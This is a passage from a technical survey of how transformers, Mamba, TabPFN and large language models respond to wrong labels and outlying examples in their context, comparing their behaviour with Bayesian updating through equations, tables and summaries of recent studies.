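where each g lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input and label at that position. The product runs up to the query. Training pushes g close to zero for examples with an outlier pattern, so they count for almost nothing and hardly reduce the weight of the examples before them. Clean examples count for less the further they are from the query. Without the gates, the model is a transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step of a standard transformer.

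Li and colleagues prove that the linear transformer predicts well if fewer than half of the examples are outliers. For Mamba, the share of outliers can approach 1, depending on their share in training and the lengths of the prompts. The outlier patterns in the test can be new, but they must contain a suitable mixture of the training patterns and be at least as strong. In simulations with 60% outliers in training, Mamba's error stayed below 1% with almost 80% outliers in the test, while the linear transformer's error was large when more than half of the test examples were outliers. Mamba is harder to train, and the proof for it requires more training steps.

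The next table shows the accuracy of three-layer networks when half of the examples were outliers.

| Position of outliers | Mamba | Linear attention | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest from the query | 99.7% | 93.7% | 99.4% |
| Random | 99.7% | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| Closest to the query | 82.7% | 94.0% | 99.3% |

Mamba weights recent examples more heavily, so it does worse when the outliers come last. Their position would not matter if Mamba's gates for outliers were exactly zero, so the trained gates are evidently less strict than the ideal ones. Li and colleagues raised accuracy in this case to about 95% by placing outliers next to the query in the second half of training. Standard softmax attention did not have this weakness. When 80% of the examples were outliers in random positions, its accuracy was about 96%, compared with 68% for linear attention. The gap between Mamba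 and the linear transformer is therefore weak evidence about the transformers used in most language models.

A Bayesian who knows that marked examples have random labels would ignore those labels, however common they are, and use the rest. Mamba approximates this rule without having to detect labels that disagree with the others, because the marker identifies the unreliable examples in advance. Someone who accidentally types the wrong nationality in a prompt leaves no such marker. However, Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which Mamba also outperformed linear transformers at regression with many outliers.

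### Departures from the Bayesian predictor

The comparisons with Bayes' rule assume that the network is close to the best predictor for its training data. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, in *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning*, found exceptions when they trained transformers on several function classes together. Networks trained on very few classes could also learn classes absent from the training data. A Bayesian whose prior covers only the training classes would not generalise this way.

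The departure from Bayes' rule was sometimes temporary. In these cases, the networks first generalised to the full range of tasks, then lost this ability as further training fitted them more closely to the training distribution. Panwar and colleagues call this "forgetting". Two networks with the same training data may therefore treat an unfamiliar prompt differently if one trained for longer. Longer training might also change how a network reacts to a wrong example, but Panwar and colleagues varied the functions, not the errors.

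## TabPFN and tables with wrong labels

TabPFN is a transformer that people use on real data, and its prompt is a whole table. The table might list patients' test results, with their diagnoses as the labels. Given a new row without a label, the network predicts the label in a single pass. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it as a prior-data fitted network on about 130 million artificial tables and no real ones. On 29 real classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed the strongest rival methods, which had been tuned for four hours.

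The designers wrote the program that generated the tables, so they chose both the prior and the likelihood. For each table, the program draws a random causal graph, in which every node holds a vector computed from the nodes that cause it. Small neural networks and decision trees connect the nodes, and each connection adds normally distributed noise. Some nodes become the table's features and another becomes its label. To produce a class label, the program compares the label node's vector with several random vectors and records which is nearest.

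The noise therefore comes before the label. It can easily push a row across a nearby class boundary, but rarely across a distant one. Hollmann and colleagues describe no step that replaces a finished label with a wrong one. The program can still imitate such errors to some extent, because a table shows only some of the nodes. If a hidden node affects the label, two rows with the same features can have different labels.

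### Random flips in large tables

Suppose a table has two classes, 0 and 1, and each label is flipped with probability ρ, whatever the row. If the true label of a row with features x is 1 with probability η(x), the recorded label is 1 with probability

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · η(x).

For ρ below 1/2, this exceeds 1/2 exactly when η(x) does. A method that forecasts the recorded labels well will therefore choose the right class without identifying any wrong labels. The flips only make the difference between the classes harder to detect. Near the boundary, telling which class is more common takes about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many rows, or about 6 times as many at ρ = 0.3 and 25 times at ρ = 0.4.

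Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, tested the network on flips of this kind, using data from two artificial models with five features. In one model, 90% of rows belong to class 1, and the two classes have normally distributed features with centres three standard deviations apart. In the other, the features are uniform and the probability of class 1 rises with distance from a central point, so the best boundary is a circle. They flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels, then tested on 10,000 rows with correct labels. They measured how far each method's error rate exceeded that of the optimal classifier, which knows η(x), and averaged this over 1,000 repetitions.

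With clean labels, TabPFN matched the optimal classifier once the table had more than 2,000 rows. With 30% of labels flipped, it came close to the optimum with about 5,000 rows or more. It also worked with 40% flipped in large tables, but in small ones it did much worse than at 30%. The formula predicts this kind of gap, since raising the flip rate from 30% to 40% quadruples the number of rows needed.

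Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, was not robust. It fits a normal distribution to each labelled class, with the same spread for both. These assumptions are exactly right for the first model when the labels are correct. With 30% of the labels flipped, about 79% of the rows labelled 0 belong to class 1, and they pull the fitted centre of class 0 towards the other class. With unlimited rows, the boundary would move from −0.73 to −1.30 on the one informative feature, and the error rate would rise from 3.4% to 4.4%. Like the Bayesian who assumed normal noise, the method fails because its likelihood does not allow for wrong rows.

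Tests on real data suggest the same, although they compare methods with each other and not with an optimum. *TabICLv2* (2026) presents a similar network. Its performance tended to fall less than that of tree-based methods when up to half of the training labels in six datasets were random. With two classes, a random label is right about half the time, so at most about a quarter of the labels were wrong. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), the inputs were numerical summaries of images, text and sound, and TabPFN beat classical methods more often with 20% of labels flipped than with none. This shows that the classical methods lost more accuracy, but TabPFN may have lost some too.

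These results depend on errors being equally likely in both directions. If 40% of the 1s were recorded as 0s and no 0s as 1s, the recorded label would be 1 with probability 0.6 · η(x). A method that predicts recorded labels would choose class 1 only where η(x) is above 0.83, and adding more rows would not change this.

Even symmetric flips distort the forecast probabilities. If a row certainly belongs to class 1 and ρ = 0.3, the correct forecast is a 70% chance that its recorded label is 1. TabPFN's training encourages this forecast because the program draws the table and the test rows from the same process, as Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN*. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, trained their estimators to recover the true mean behind contaminated data. Error rates don't reveal this difference, since forecasts of 70% and 100% lead to the same choice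 of class.

### What the attention weights measure

Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, flipped up to 35% of the labels in an artificial table with 6,000 rows, two informative features and 14 random ones. TabPFN's ROC-AUC, the probability that it ranks a random row of class 1 above a random row of class 0, did not decline. Symmetric flips leave the correct ranking unchanged. Near the class boundary, 6,000 rows with 35% of their labels flipped carry about as much information as 540 clean rows, which is still plenty for two informative features.

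Hu and Ghelichi also examined attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. TabPFN alternates between attention across the columns of a row and attention across the rows of a column. They measured attention across columns, averaged over all rows, and found that most of it went to the two informative features even with 35% of labels flipped. In an early layer, the label column gave less weight to itself than to other columns, which Hu and Ghelichi take as a sign that TabPFN gives less weight to unreliable labels.

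An average over all rows can't show whether rows with wrong labels count for less than the others or the whole label column is discounted uniformly, which would resemble tempering. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the attention that flipped and unflipped rows receive from other rows. Hu and Ghelichi call their explanation speculative and suggest training similar networks on different artificial data to find out where the robustness comes from.

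### Where an unforeseen error falls

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, divide the error of such a network into three parts. They measure error as the average log loss in excess of a forecaster who knows the true task. Context error is what even an exact Bayesian would lose because a finite table leaves the task uncertain. Amortisation error is the gap between the exact posterior predictive and the network's forecast, averaged over tables from the training program. Prior error arises because real tasks differ from those in the program. In full,

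excess loss = coverage + λ · (amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) · off-support.

Here λ is the share of real tasks that could be matched by changing how often the program produces each of its tasks. The other three terms make up the prior error. Coverage is zero if the program can produce every real task. Transport is positive when real tasks are concentrated where the network does badly. The off-support term is the extra loss on tasks the program can't produce, compared with the closest task it can.

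A kind of corruption that the program never generates belongs in the off-support term, and the outcome depends on how the network generalises, as it does for any context that training never produces. If the program generates the corruption too rarely, the loss is mainly transport.

The formula assumes that the answer to the query comes from the same process as the table, so it doesn't exactly fit flips that affect only the table. The natural remedy is to train with corrupted tables but clean answers, as Wu and colleagues did.

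Errors outside the program's range are not always harmful. Hülskamp and colleagues also count tables larger than any in training as off-support. TabPFN's training tables had at most 2,048 rows, so its near-optimal results with 30% flips and 5,000 rows were on tables outside that range. But when Zhang and colleagues gave TabPFN a linear regression with 100 features, each with a coefficient of 1, it did much worse than least squares and did not improve with more rows. They suspect that such tasks are rare in TabPFN's training data but can't check, because the training tables are not public. For the same reason, outsiders can't tell how many of those tables resembled ones with flipped labels.

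Amortisation error seems to be small. To measure it, Hülskamp and colleagues took realistic features from an existing program and generated the labels with a random neural network, so that a conventional sampler could approximate the exact answer. A network trained on these tables closely matched the sampler, and most of the remaining difference came from a small share of inputs. They also trained several networks on separate data from the same program. These networks still disagreed on a few percent of real test rows even when more training data hardly improved their average loss, probably because those rows are rare under the prior.

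This suggests a way to test whether training data determined how a network responds to a wrong example. If independently trained networks respond differently to the same outlier, their training data did not determine the response. Agreement is weaker evidence that it did, since networks with the same architecture may share a mistake.

Choosing the training data deliberately also requires guessing what real corruption looks like. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of TabPFN retrained on causal models that change over time, which should have prepared it for new rows that differ from the table. Across their 14 datasets, the retraining did not close the performance gap, and it made the results worse on three.

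### The influence of one row

The most direct way to measure a row's influence is to delete it and run the network again. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, define the influence of row i on a query as

loss without row i − loss with row i,

which is positive if the row helps. An influence curve changes a row's value, while this measure removes the row altogether. A table with n rows requires n further passes, so Benihaddadene and colleagues also devised an approximation that needs only one. They take the vector m that the network computes for each row and fit a ridge regression from these vectors to the labels. They then calculate how the regression's loss on a query q would fall if row i counted slightly more:

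influence ≈ (m_qᵀ H⁻¹ mᵢ) · (r_q · rᵢ).

Here r is the regression's error on a row, and H is the matrix that ridge regression inverts. The first factor measures how similar the two rows are, and the second is positive if the regression's errors on the two rows have the same sign. When q = i, the score is large for an unusual row whose label the regression fits badly.

They tested this on 38 datasets with up to 4,096 rows each, after corrupting 20% of the labels. For two networks similar to TabPFN, the score ranked a mislabeled row above a correctly labeled one 88% to 89% of the time. The networks' internal vectors therefore contain enough information to spot many wrong labels, but this doesn't show that the networks use that information to discount those labels.

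Deleting rows can also improve the forecasts. When Benihaddadene and colleagues removed the 20% of rows that scored worst with one of these networks, the balanced accuracy of TabPFN-3, a 2026 version, rose from 59.0% to 65.0%. Removing random rows lowered it to 58.3%. A Bayesian with the right likelihood would not gain on average from discarding data. However, the ranking used a separate set of labelled rows that TabPFN-3 did not receive, so some of the gain may come from that extra information.

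Other measurements suggest that single rows can strongly affect a forecast. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that the 2025 version of TabPFN makes forecasts that resemble a vote among the labelled rows. At a late layer, attention concentrates on a handful of rows, and the largest weight averages 0.925. A vote with these weights correlates at 0.89 with the network's probabilities. When they forced the attention to be uniform, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%.

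If one row had 92.5% of the vote, flipping 30% of the labels would make about 30% of the answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues' results rule this out for their tables. Attention may spread over more rows when neighbouring labels disagree, or the six attention heads that share the vote may give the most weight to different rows. Biloš and colleagues flipped the labels of the rows closest on average to all others. This reduced TabPFN's accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, a larger drop than for an ordinary neural network fitted to the same corrupted tables.

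### One gross error in a small table

Randomly flipped labels average out only if enough rows are relevant to the query. Suppose a method takes a majority vote among nearby rows, and 30% of labels are wrong. The wrong labels outnumber the right ones about once in 100,000 cases with 100 nearby rows, but 16% of the time with five. The tests with thousands of rows are therefore weak evidence about the effect of one wrong label among ten.

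*TabICLv2* includes a benchmark on tables cut to 16 rows, where it and a version of TabPFN had the best average ranks for classification, but that test did not deliberately corrupt the labels. None of these studies flipped one label in a table of ten or twenty rows and measured how the forecast changed. The experiment would take little compute, because deleting each row in turn requires only ten or twenty passes. TICDA's approximation is least suitable for tables this small, since it assumes that removing a row leaves the vectors of the others unchanged. With 4,096 rows they change by only about 0.5%, but the change grows as the table shrinks.

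To test the effect of extreme values, Hollmann and colleagues gave each cell a 2% chance of being multiplied by a random factor. TabPFN was no more vulnerable than the other methods tested. In a table with ten columns, this procedure alters about 18% of the rows, so it measures resistance to many scattered errors rather than the influence of a single one. Some of TabPFN's protection comes from preprocessing, which can remove values more than 12 standard deviations from the mean. A single outlier among n values can lie at most √(n − 1) standard deviations from a mean that includes it, so this filter can't catch a lone outlier in a table with 145 rows or fewer.

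Preprocessing can make a wrong numerical label more harmful. TabPFN rescales numerical labels to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then converts its forecast back. If nine labels are 0 and one is 20, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 6, so the network receives −1/3 nine times and 3 once. It receives the same numbers if the outlier is 100. If its forecast is 0.1 too high on this scale, the final forecast is too high by 0.6 in the first case and by 3 in the second. The influence curve is then a sloping straight line unless the network's forecast is exactly −1/3, however well its training prepared it for outliers. Some members of TabPFN's default ensemble also apply a power transform to the labels, which would bend the line.

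## Coin flips and number series given to language models

Unlike TabPFN, a general-purpose language model has no prior or likelihood that its designers chose. The tails of its likelihood matter only if it updates roughly as some Bayesian would. Coin flips are a good way to check this because a flip has only two outcomes, and neither is an outlier unless the coin nearly always lands the same way. So if a language model overreacts to a single flip, thin tails can't be the reason.

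### The martingale property

Suppose a Bayesian who considers every bias equally likely sees heads, heads, tails. After k heads in n flips, this Bayesian's forecast for heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2), here 3/5. Now the Bayesian imagines one more flip. With probability 3/5 it is heads, which raises the forecast to 4/6, and with probability 2/5 it is tails, which lowers it to 3/6. The average is

3/5 · 4/6 + 2/5 · 3/6 = 3/5,

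so imagining a flip does not change the forecast on average. This is the martingale property. It holds for every Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable, whatever the prior and the likelihood, because imagined data contain no new information.

A language model can also continue a series of real flips with imagined ones, generating one flip at a time and adding each to its context. It fails the test if its forecasts drift on average as it adds its own output. Falck and colleagues call such a drift an "introspective hallucination".

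The tests used three kinds of data: flips of coins that land heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and short texts about patients who may have a symptom and a disease. The prompt described the distribution and stated that the observations were independent. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though not every test included every model. For coins and numbers, each model generated 200 continuations per setting.

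Two statistics measure the drift. T₁ is the average of the first half of each continuation minus the average of the second half. T₂ is the average of

(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) · zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the i-th generated value. It detects a model whose values resemble their immediate successors more than later ones. Both should be close to zero, and Falck and colleagues compared them with the range that an exact Bayesian produces in 95% of simulations. A third statistic, T₃, measures how much the estimated bias varies between continuations. This spread reflects the model's uncertainty and should shrink as the number of real observations grows.

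With 50 real coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the Bayesian range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Violations were more frequent with 100 generated flips. With the number series, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed after 100 real values with a mean of −1, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on the patient texts. T₃ shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but came closer to that rate in Mistral and the larger GPT-3.

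### What a violation rules out

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They compare the models with one particular Bayesian reasoner for each kind of data, but with this much data the choice of reasoner hardly matters. Replacing the uniform prior for the coin with one that strongly favours tails changed the acceptable range by about 0.0001.

Someone who follows Bayes' rule can still fail the test if they think that order matters, either because they suspect that the coin may change or because they treat the flips as ordinary text, which has a direction. But the prompt described the observations as independent, so this explains the result only if the model disregarded that instruction. A model that approximates Bayesian inference well but occasionally deviates from it could also fail. If it deviates with a probability of 1% at each step, 63%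 of its continuations of length 100 contain at least one deviation. For this reason, Falck and colleagues kept most continuations short and removed outlying ones.

The test also provides little evidence about wrong examples. It conditions the model on its own samples, which are presumably plausible under the model, whereas a wrong example comes from outside and may be something the model would almost never generate.

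### Poor priors

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They asked small open models to complete 50 versions of a phrase such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt barely helped the models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Including the results of flips in the prompt worked much better. Three flips clearly improved the forecasts of Llama 3.1 8B, and more flips moved them closer to the true bias, though some error remained after 100.

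Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to poor priors rather than faulty updating. This is plausible for short prompts, but the influence of a prior should fade as flips accumulate. Suppose a prior centred on 70% heads carries as much weight as 14 flips, and the coin lands heads 20% of the time. The expected forecast starts at 0.70, falls to about 0.49 after ten flips and reaches 0.26 after a hundred. An error that remains after many more flips, or that goes in both directions, needs another explanation.

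### Forgetting older evidence

Gupta and colleagues found a candidate for the wrong model when they changed the coin halfway through a sequence. The first 50 flips came from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and the next 50 from a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a single coin described the language models' forecasts poorly. A version that gradually gives earlier flips less weight described them better. At each flip, it multiplies the counts of heads (α) and tails (β) by a discount factor γ, then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. Its forecast probability of heads is α/(α + β).

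The latest flip then has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. However long the sequence, the weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a long sequence has about the same total weight as ten undiscounted flips. The latest flip therefore carries about a tenth of the total, compared with about a hundredth for the latest of 100 flips without discounting.

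The table takes the discount factors that Gupta and colleagues fitted and applies them to a different sequence, nine heads followed by a tail. The counts of heads and tails both start at 1.

| Learner | γ | Forecast for heads after nine heads | After one more flip, a tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, no discounting | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
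| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | >0.99 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | >0.99 | 0.31 |

After a long run of heads, a single tail lowers the forecast probability of heads to γ. If γ is below 1/2, the learner gives the latest example more weight than all earlier ones combined, so one contrary example at the end of the prompt reverses its answer. Four of the eight models had a fitted γ below 1/2. Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight, but that is true only of the models with γ near 0.9.

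Discounting also increases the effect of an extreme number that comes last. If the 20 comes last in the earlier series of nine zeros and one 20, with the same normal prior and noise, the estimate is 1.8 without discounting, 2.9 with γ = 0.9 and 10.0 with γ = 0.5.

In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) extended the analysis to dice and normally distributed numbers. Their learner raises its current posterior to the power γ before each update. This resembles tempering, but the learner repeats it at every step, so the oldest evidence loses the most weight. They fitted γ to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, each with and without instruction tuning. The fitted γ was below 1 for every model on both tasks and varied between model families.

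Zhang and colleagues also split the forecasting error into two parts: the gap between a model and its best-fitting discounted learner, and the gap between that learner and the truth. The first part was typically under 13% of the total, and they infer that the models update in a principled way. But any learner is far from the truth just after a sudden change, which makes the second part large and the first part's share small even if the fit is mediocre.

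Both studies changed the source halfway through, so it was useful to give older data less weight. A Bayesian who expected such changes would do the same, so a γ below 1 fitted to these sequences is evidence only against a Bayesian who assumes that the source never changes. Fitting γ to only the first 50 observations would test more fairly how the models treat a stable source.

The martingale test can't settle the matter, because it does not detect this kind of forgetting. If the learner's forecast is α/N, with N = α + β, its average forecast after one imagined flip is

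(γα + α/N) / (γN + 1) = α/N,

exactly as before. The learner passes even though it isn't Bayesian for exchangeable data, since the order of the flips changes its forecast. T₃ could expose it, because a learner with a limited memory does not become steadily more certain.

### How firmly a model holds a belief

A forecast of 1/2 may rest on one head in two tosses or on twenty in forty. Another head raises the first forecast to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the forecast the content of a belief and measure its weight by the number of new observations it is worth. They give a model n old tosses with a proportion π of heads, then m new ones with a proportion κ, and fit

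forecast = c + a · π + S · κ.

The weight is w = m · a/S. For a Bayesian with a uniform prior, a = n/(n + m + 2) and S = m/(n + m + 2), so w = n. Because w depends on the ratio a/S, it doesn't change if a model compresses all its probabilities towards the middle.

After 64 old tosses, 16 new ones should give a slope S of 16/82, or 0.20. Only three of the six models that Li and colleagues ran locally gave next-toss forecasts suitable for this comparison. All three reacted too strongly to the new tosses when these were on a separate line that introduced them as new observations.

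| Model | S, new tosses on a separate line | S, new tosses on the same line | Weight of the 64 old tosses, separate line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.20 | 0.20 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.00 | 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.71 | 0.08 | about 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.76 | 0.18 | 21 |

When the share of heads among the 16 new tosses rose from 25% to 75%, the Bayesian's forecast rose by 0.10 and Qwen3 8B's by about 0.36. But when the same tosses continued the line of old ones, Llama's forecast did not respond to them and Qwen3 8B's barely changed.

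This dependence on layout is hard to reconcile with a discount factor that is a property of the model alone. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a γ of 0.47, which would give the last 16 tosses practically all the weight, whichever lines they were on. When Li and colleagues wrote 100 flips as prose, the format Gupta and colleagues used, this model did depend almost entirely on the later half. The fitted discount factor therefore describes the model and the format together. The text described the new observations as coming from "this coin", so a Bayesian had little reason to take a separate line as a hint that the coin had changed. Such a hint also would not explain why the model ignores tosses on the same line.

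The forecast also depends on how the question is asked. Li and colleagues also asked the models how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. A Bayesian would use the same posterior for both forecasts, but Llama's answer hardly depended on a record of 64 tosses, though its forecast for the next toss followed that record closely. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, and two ways of asking for an estimate, 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt wrote them out, and as much as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

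Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the amount of evidence afresh from whatever text they attend to, rather than keeping a running count. Their best support comes from three models allowed to reason before answering. These models wrote down the totals, added the new tosses and answered from the sum, even when they had miscounted. They then weighted the 64 tosses as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave weights near 64, though Claude's reasoning can't be switched off. The errors are therefore typical of direct answers, and a model that reasons first may not make them.

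### Rates reported by unreliable sources

One of Li and colleagues' experiments comes close to the problem of wrong examples, because the evidence itself may be wrong. The prompt contains a source's report of the probability of heads, and adds that the source's earlier reports were accurate 95% or 55% of the time. Li and colleagues' reference is a Bayesian who believes that the source is right with probability r and otherwise uninformative. This is a contamination model for reports. If the reported rate is s, the Bayesian's forecast before any tosses is

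r · s + (1 − r)/2.

For a reported rate of 0.75, the forecast probability of heads is 0.74 with the reliable source and 0.64 with the unreliable one. If only 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the probability that the report is right drops to about 1% for the reliable source and below 0.1% for the unreliable one, and both forecasts end near 0.28. A Bayesian of this kind gives a doubtful report less weight from the start and stops relying on it once the tosses contradict it.

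When asked for the expected number of heads, only Qwen3 32B, of the six local models, both gave the unreliable source less weight before any tosses and reduced that source's weight more as tosses came in. Before any tosses, the slope of its estimate on the source's report was 0.82 for the unreliable source and 0.99 for the reliable one. After 16 tosses, 45% and 83% of these effects remained, respectively. Qwen3 8B initially weighted both sources equally but later reduced the weight of the unreliable report more. Gemma 3 12B discounted the unreliable source at first but did not drop its report later, and Llama 3.1 8B did neither.

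Even for Qwen3 32B, the size of the effects was far from the Bayesian reference. The reference's initial slope equals r, so the slope should have been 0.55 for the unreliable source. By the same formula, only 7% to 8% of either report's effect should remain after 16 tosses with 25% or 75% heads, averaged over tosses that agree with the report and tosses that contradict it. These models rely on a stated rate for too long, although they may also give too little weight to a written record of tosses. Their reliance on reported rates weakened more easily when they were asked for the probability of the next toss, so it also depends on the question.

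### Variable names as priors

Newer models behave more like Bayesians in a study of numerical prediction, *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study used textbook formulas in which two inputs have different roles. For example, a beam's depth affects how far it bends much more than its width does. In the basic prompt, the two inputs were equal in each example, so only their names indicated which role each one had. The models then predicted outputs for unequal inputs. A score of +1 means the predictions match the formula with the roles the names indicate, and −1 means they match it with the roles swapped.

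The researchers then replaced some or all of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. When all five contradicted them, the median score across five models fell from 0.89 to −0.24. When the inputs had neutral labels, it fell from 0 to −0.86. The names therefore slowed the change, as a prior would. Their influence ranged from very strong in Gemini 3 Flash to almost none in DeepSeek-V3.2.

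To test whether the change follows Bayes' rule, Ma and colleagues ran a longer version with 20 examples and fitted an observer who considers only the two assignments of roles. After k contradicting examples, its log odds in favour of the names are

a − k · b,

where a is the contribution of the names and b is the evidence in each contradicting example. With neutral labels, a is zero. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject this observer for any of the five models. The poorest fit was for DeepSeek-V3.2, with P = 0.15.

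This is fairly weak support for Bayesian updating. The observer has two adjustable parameters for each model and task, and it was fitted to medians over ten cases, so a wrong curve could pass the test, as DeepSeek-V3.2 shows. When Ma and colleagues fitted the observer to prompts with at most five contradicting examples and predicted the rest, it missed DeepSeek's scores by 0.40 on average, yet the test on all the data did not reject it. For the other four models, the predicted influence of the names correlated with the observed influence at 0.87 to 0.997. That is stronger evidence, but each correlation uses only four points, and almost any smoothly declining curve would correlate well with them.

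The prompts with five examples fit less well. An observer who goes from 0 to −0.86 after five contradicting examples should reach −0.25 after one and −0.47 after two. With neutral labels, the median scores were 0.00 and −0.11. The comparison is rough because the medians combine different models and tasks, but it suggests the first contradicting examples count for less than later ones. A learner that allows for errors might behave this way.

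A median of −0.86 after five examples corresponds to a b of about 0.5, so each contradicting example multiplies the odds by only 1.7. The outputs under the two assignments differed by at least 25%, so a Bayesian who assumed normal noise of about 5% would consider a single contradicting example nearly conclusive, with odds of more than 20,000 to 1. The models' responses are more like those of a Bayesian who expects errors of 20% or more. The test can't show what shape of noise distribution the responses imply, because b is fitted freely and none of the contradicting examples was an isolated absurd value.

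Work on perception gives similarly qualified support. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models on estimating lengths, positions, distances and durations. Capable models often relied more on prior expectations when the images were blurred, as a Bayesian would. But the score for this behaviour counts only the direction of each change. GPT-5 Mini also combined text and images inefficiently, though it was nearly perfect on text.

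### Overreaction without thin tails

A model can be oversensitive to one wrong example without assigning errors almost no probability. The clearest alternative explanation is forgetting. If γ is below 1/2, a single contrary coin flip reverses the forecast when it comes last, even though thin tails play no part in coin flips. A second explanation is that the model gives written records little weight. If 64 tosses count for only 6 to 21, new evidence moves the forecast too far, especially when the layout sets it apart.

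Poor priors are a less convincing explanation, because their influence should fade as good examples accumulate. The experiments with reported rates and variable names mostly show the opposite problem, in which models revise earlier beliefs too slowly.

Thin-tailed noise could still explain an overreaction to a wrong example in prompts with more than two outcomes. A Bayesian who treats the examples as exchangeable reacts equally strongly wherever the wrong example appears and however the lines are arranged. If the Bayesian also assumes thin-tailed noise, the reaction grows as the wrong output becomes more extreme. If the overreaction disappears when the wrong example moves to an earlier line, that would suggest forgetting or layout as the cause instead.

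## One wrong example among eight in a language model's prompt

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, moved a single wrong example through every position in a language model's prompt, among three, five or seven right examples. They counted how often the model's answer changed.

In their first task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. One of their prompts gives the examples

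8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5, 9 ? 4 = 13

and then asks for 6 ? 3. The example with 7 and 2 is wrong, because it subtracts while the others add. The correct answer is 9, and a model that follows the wrong example answers 3. The second task uses invented words for colours and objects. The word "zandolex" might mean purple in every example but one, where it means blue, and the model must give the colour of a new object described with that word.

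Jiao and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion. Both tasks depend on the examples. Without any, the models were right 32% to 42% of the time on the operator task, which is close to guessing among three operators, and 3% to 8% of the time on the invented words. With four to eight correct examples, they scored 69% to 100%.

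One wrong example reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by up to 58 points in the operator task. These figures appear to cover all three prompt lengths, not just eight-example prompts, but the drop persisted with eight examples. When Qwen3 4B went from a right answer to a wrong one in the operator task, 81% of the new answers followed the wrong example's operator. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figure was 71%. Choosing at random between the two wrong operators would give 50%.

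The prompts instructed the models to write out their reasoning before answering, and the models always chose the most probable next token. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens. If a response contained no clearly marked answer, the scoring program used the last number in the response. Some wrong answers may therefore come from responses that reached the limit partway through reasoning about the wrong operator. Jiao and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

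### Seven examples against one

Suppose a Bayesian considers only two rules, A and B, and thinks them equally likely at first. Under either rule, an example follows the rule with probability 1 − ε and follows the other rule by mistake with probability ε. Seven examples follow A and one follows B. Rule A gives this evidence a probability of (1 − ε)⁷ · ε, and rule B gives it (1 − ε) · ε⁷, so

odds in favour of A = ((1 − ε)/ε)⁶.

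The exponent is 6 because the wrong example cancels one of the seven right ones. With an error rate of 10%, the odds are 9⁶, or 531,441 to 1. With an error rate of 40%, they are 11 to 1. The odds would be higher in the operator task, because a mistake could also produce the third operator's result. If mistakes are split equally between the two wrong operators, an error rate of 40% gives odds of 3⁶, or 729 to 1.

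Assuming fewer errors makes this Bayesian more certain of A. At an error rate of 1%, the odds are 99⁶, more than 900 billion to 1, because seven of the examples are mistakes under rule B and only one is under rule A. The calculation fails only at an error rate of exactly zero, when neither rule can produce all eight examples and Bayes' rule excludes both. A likelihood that allows too few errors therefore can't by itself explain why the models answered by rule B. The Bayesian also needs another hypothesis that fits all eight examples without a mistake.

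One such hypothesis is that each example draws its rule anew, with some unknown probability p of drawing A. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, the eight examples have a probability of

∫₀¹ p⁷(1 − p) dp = 1/72.

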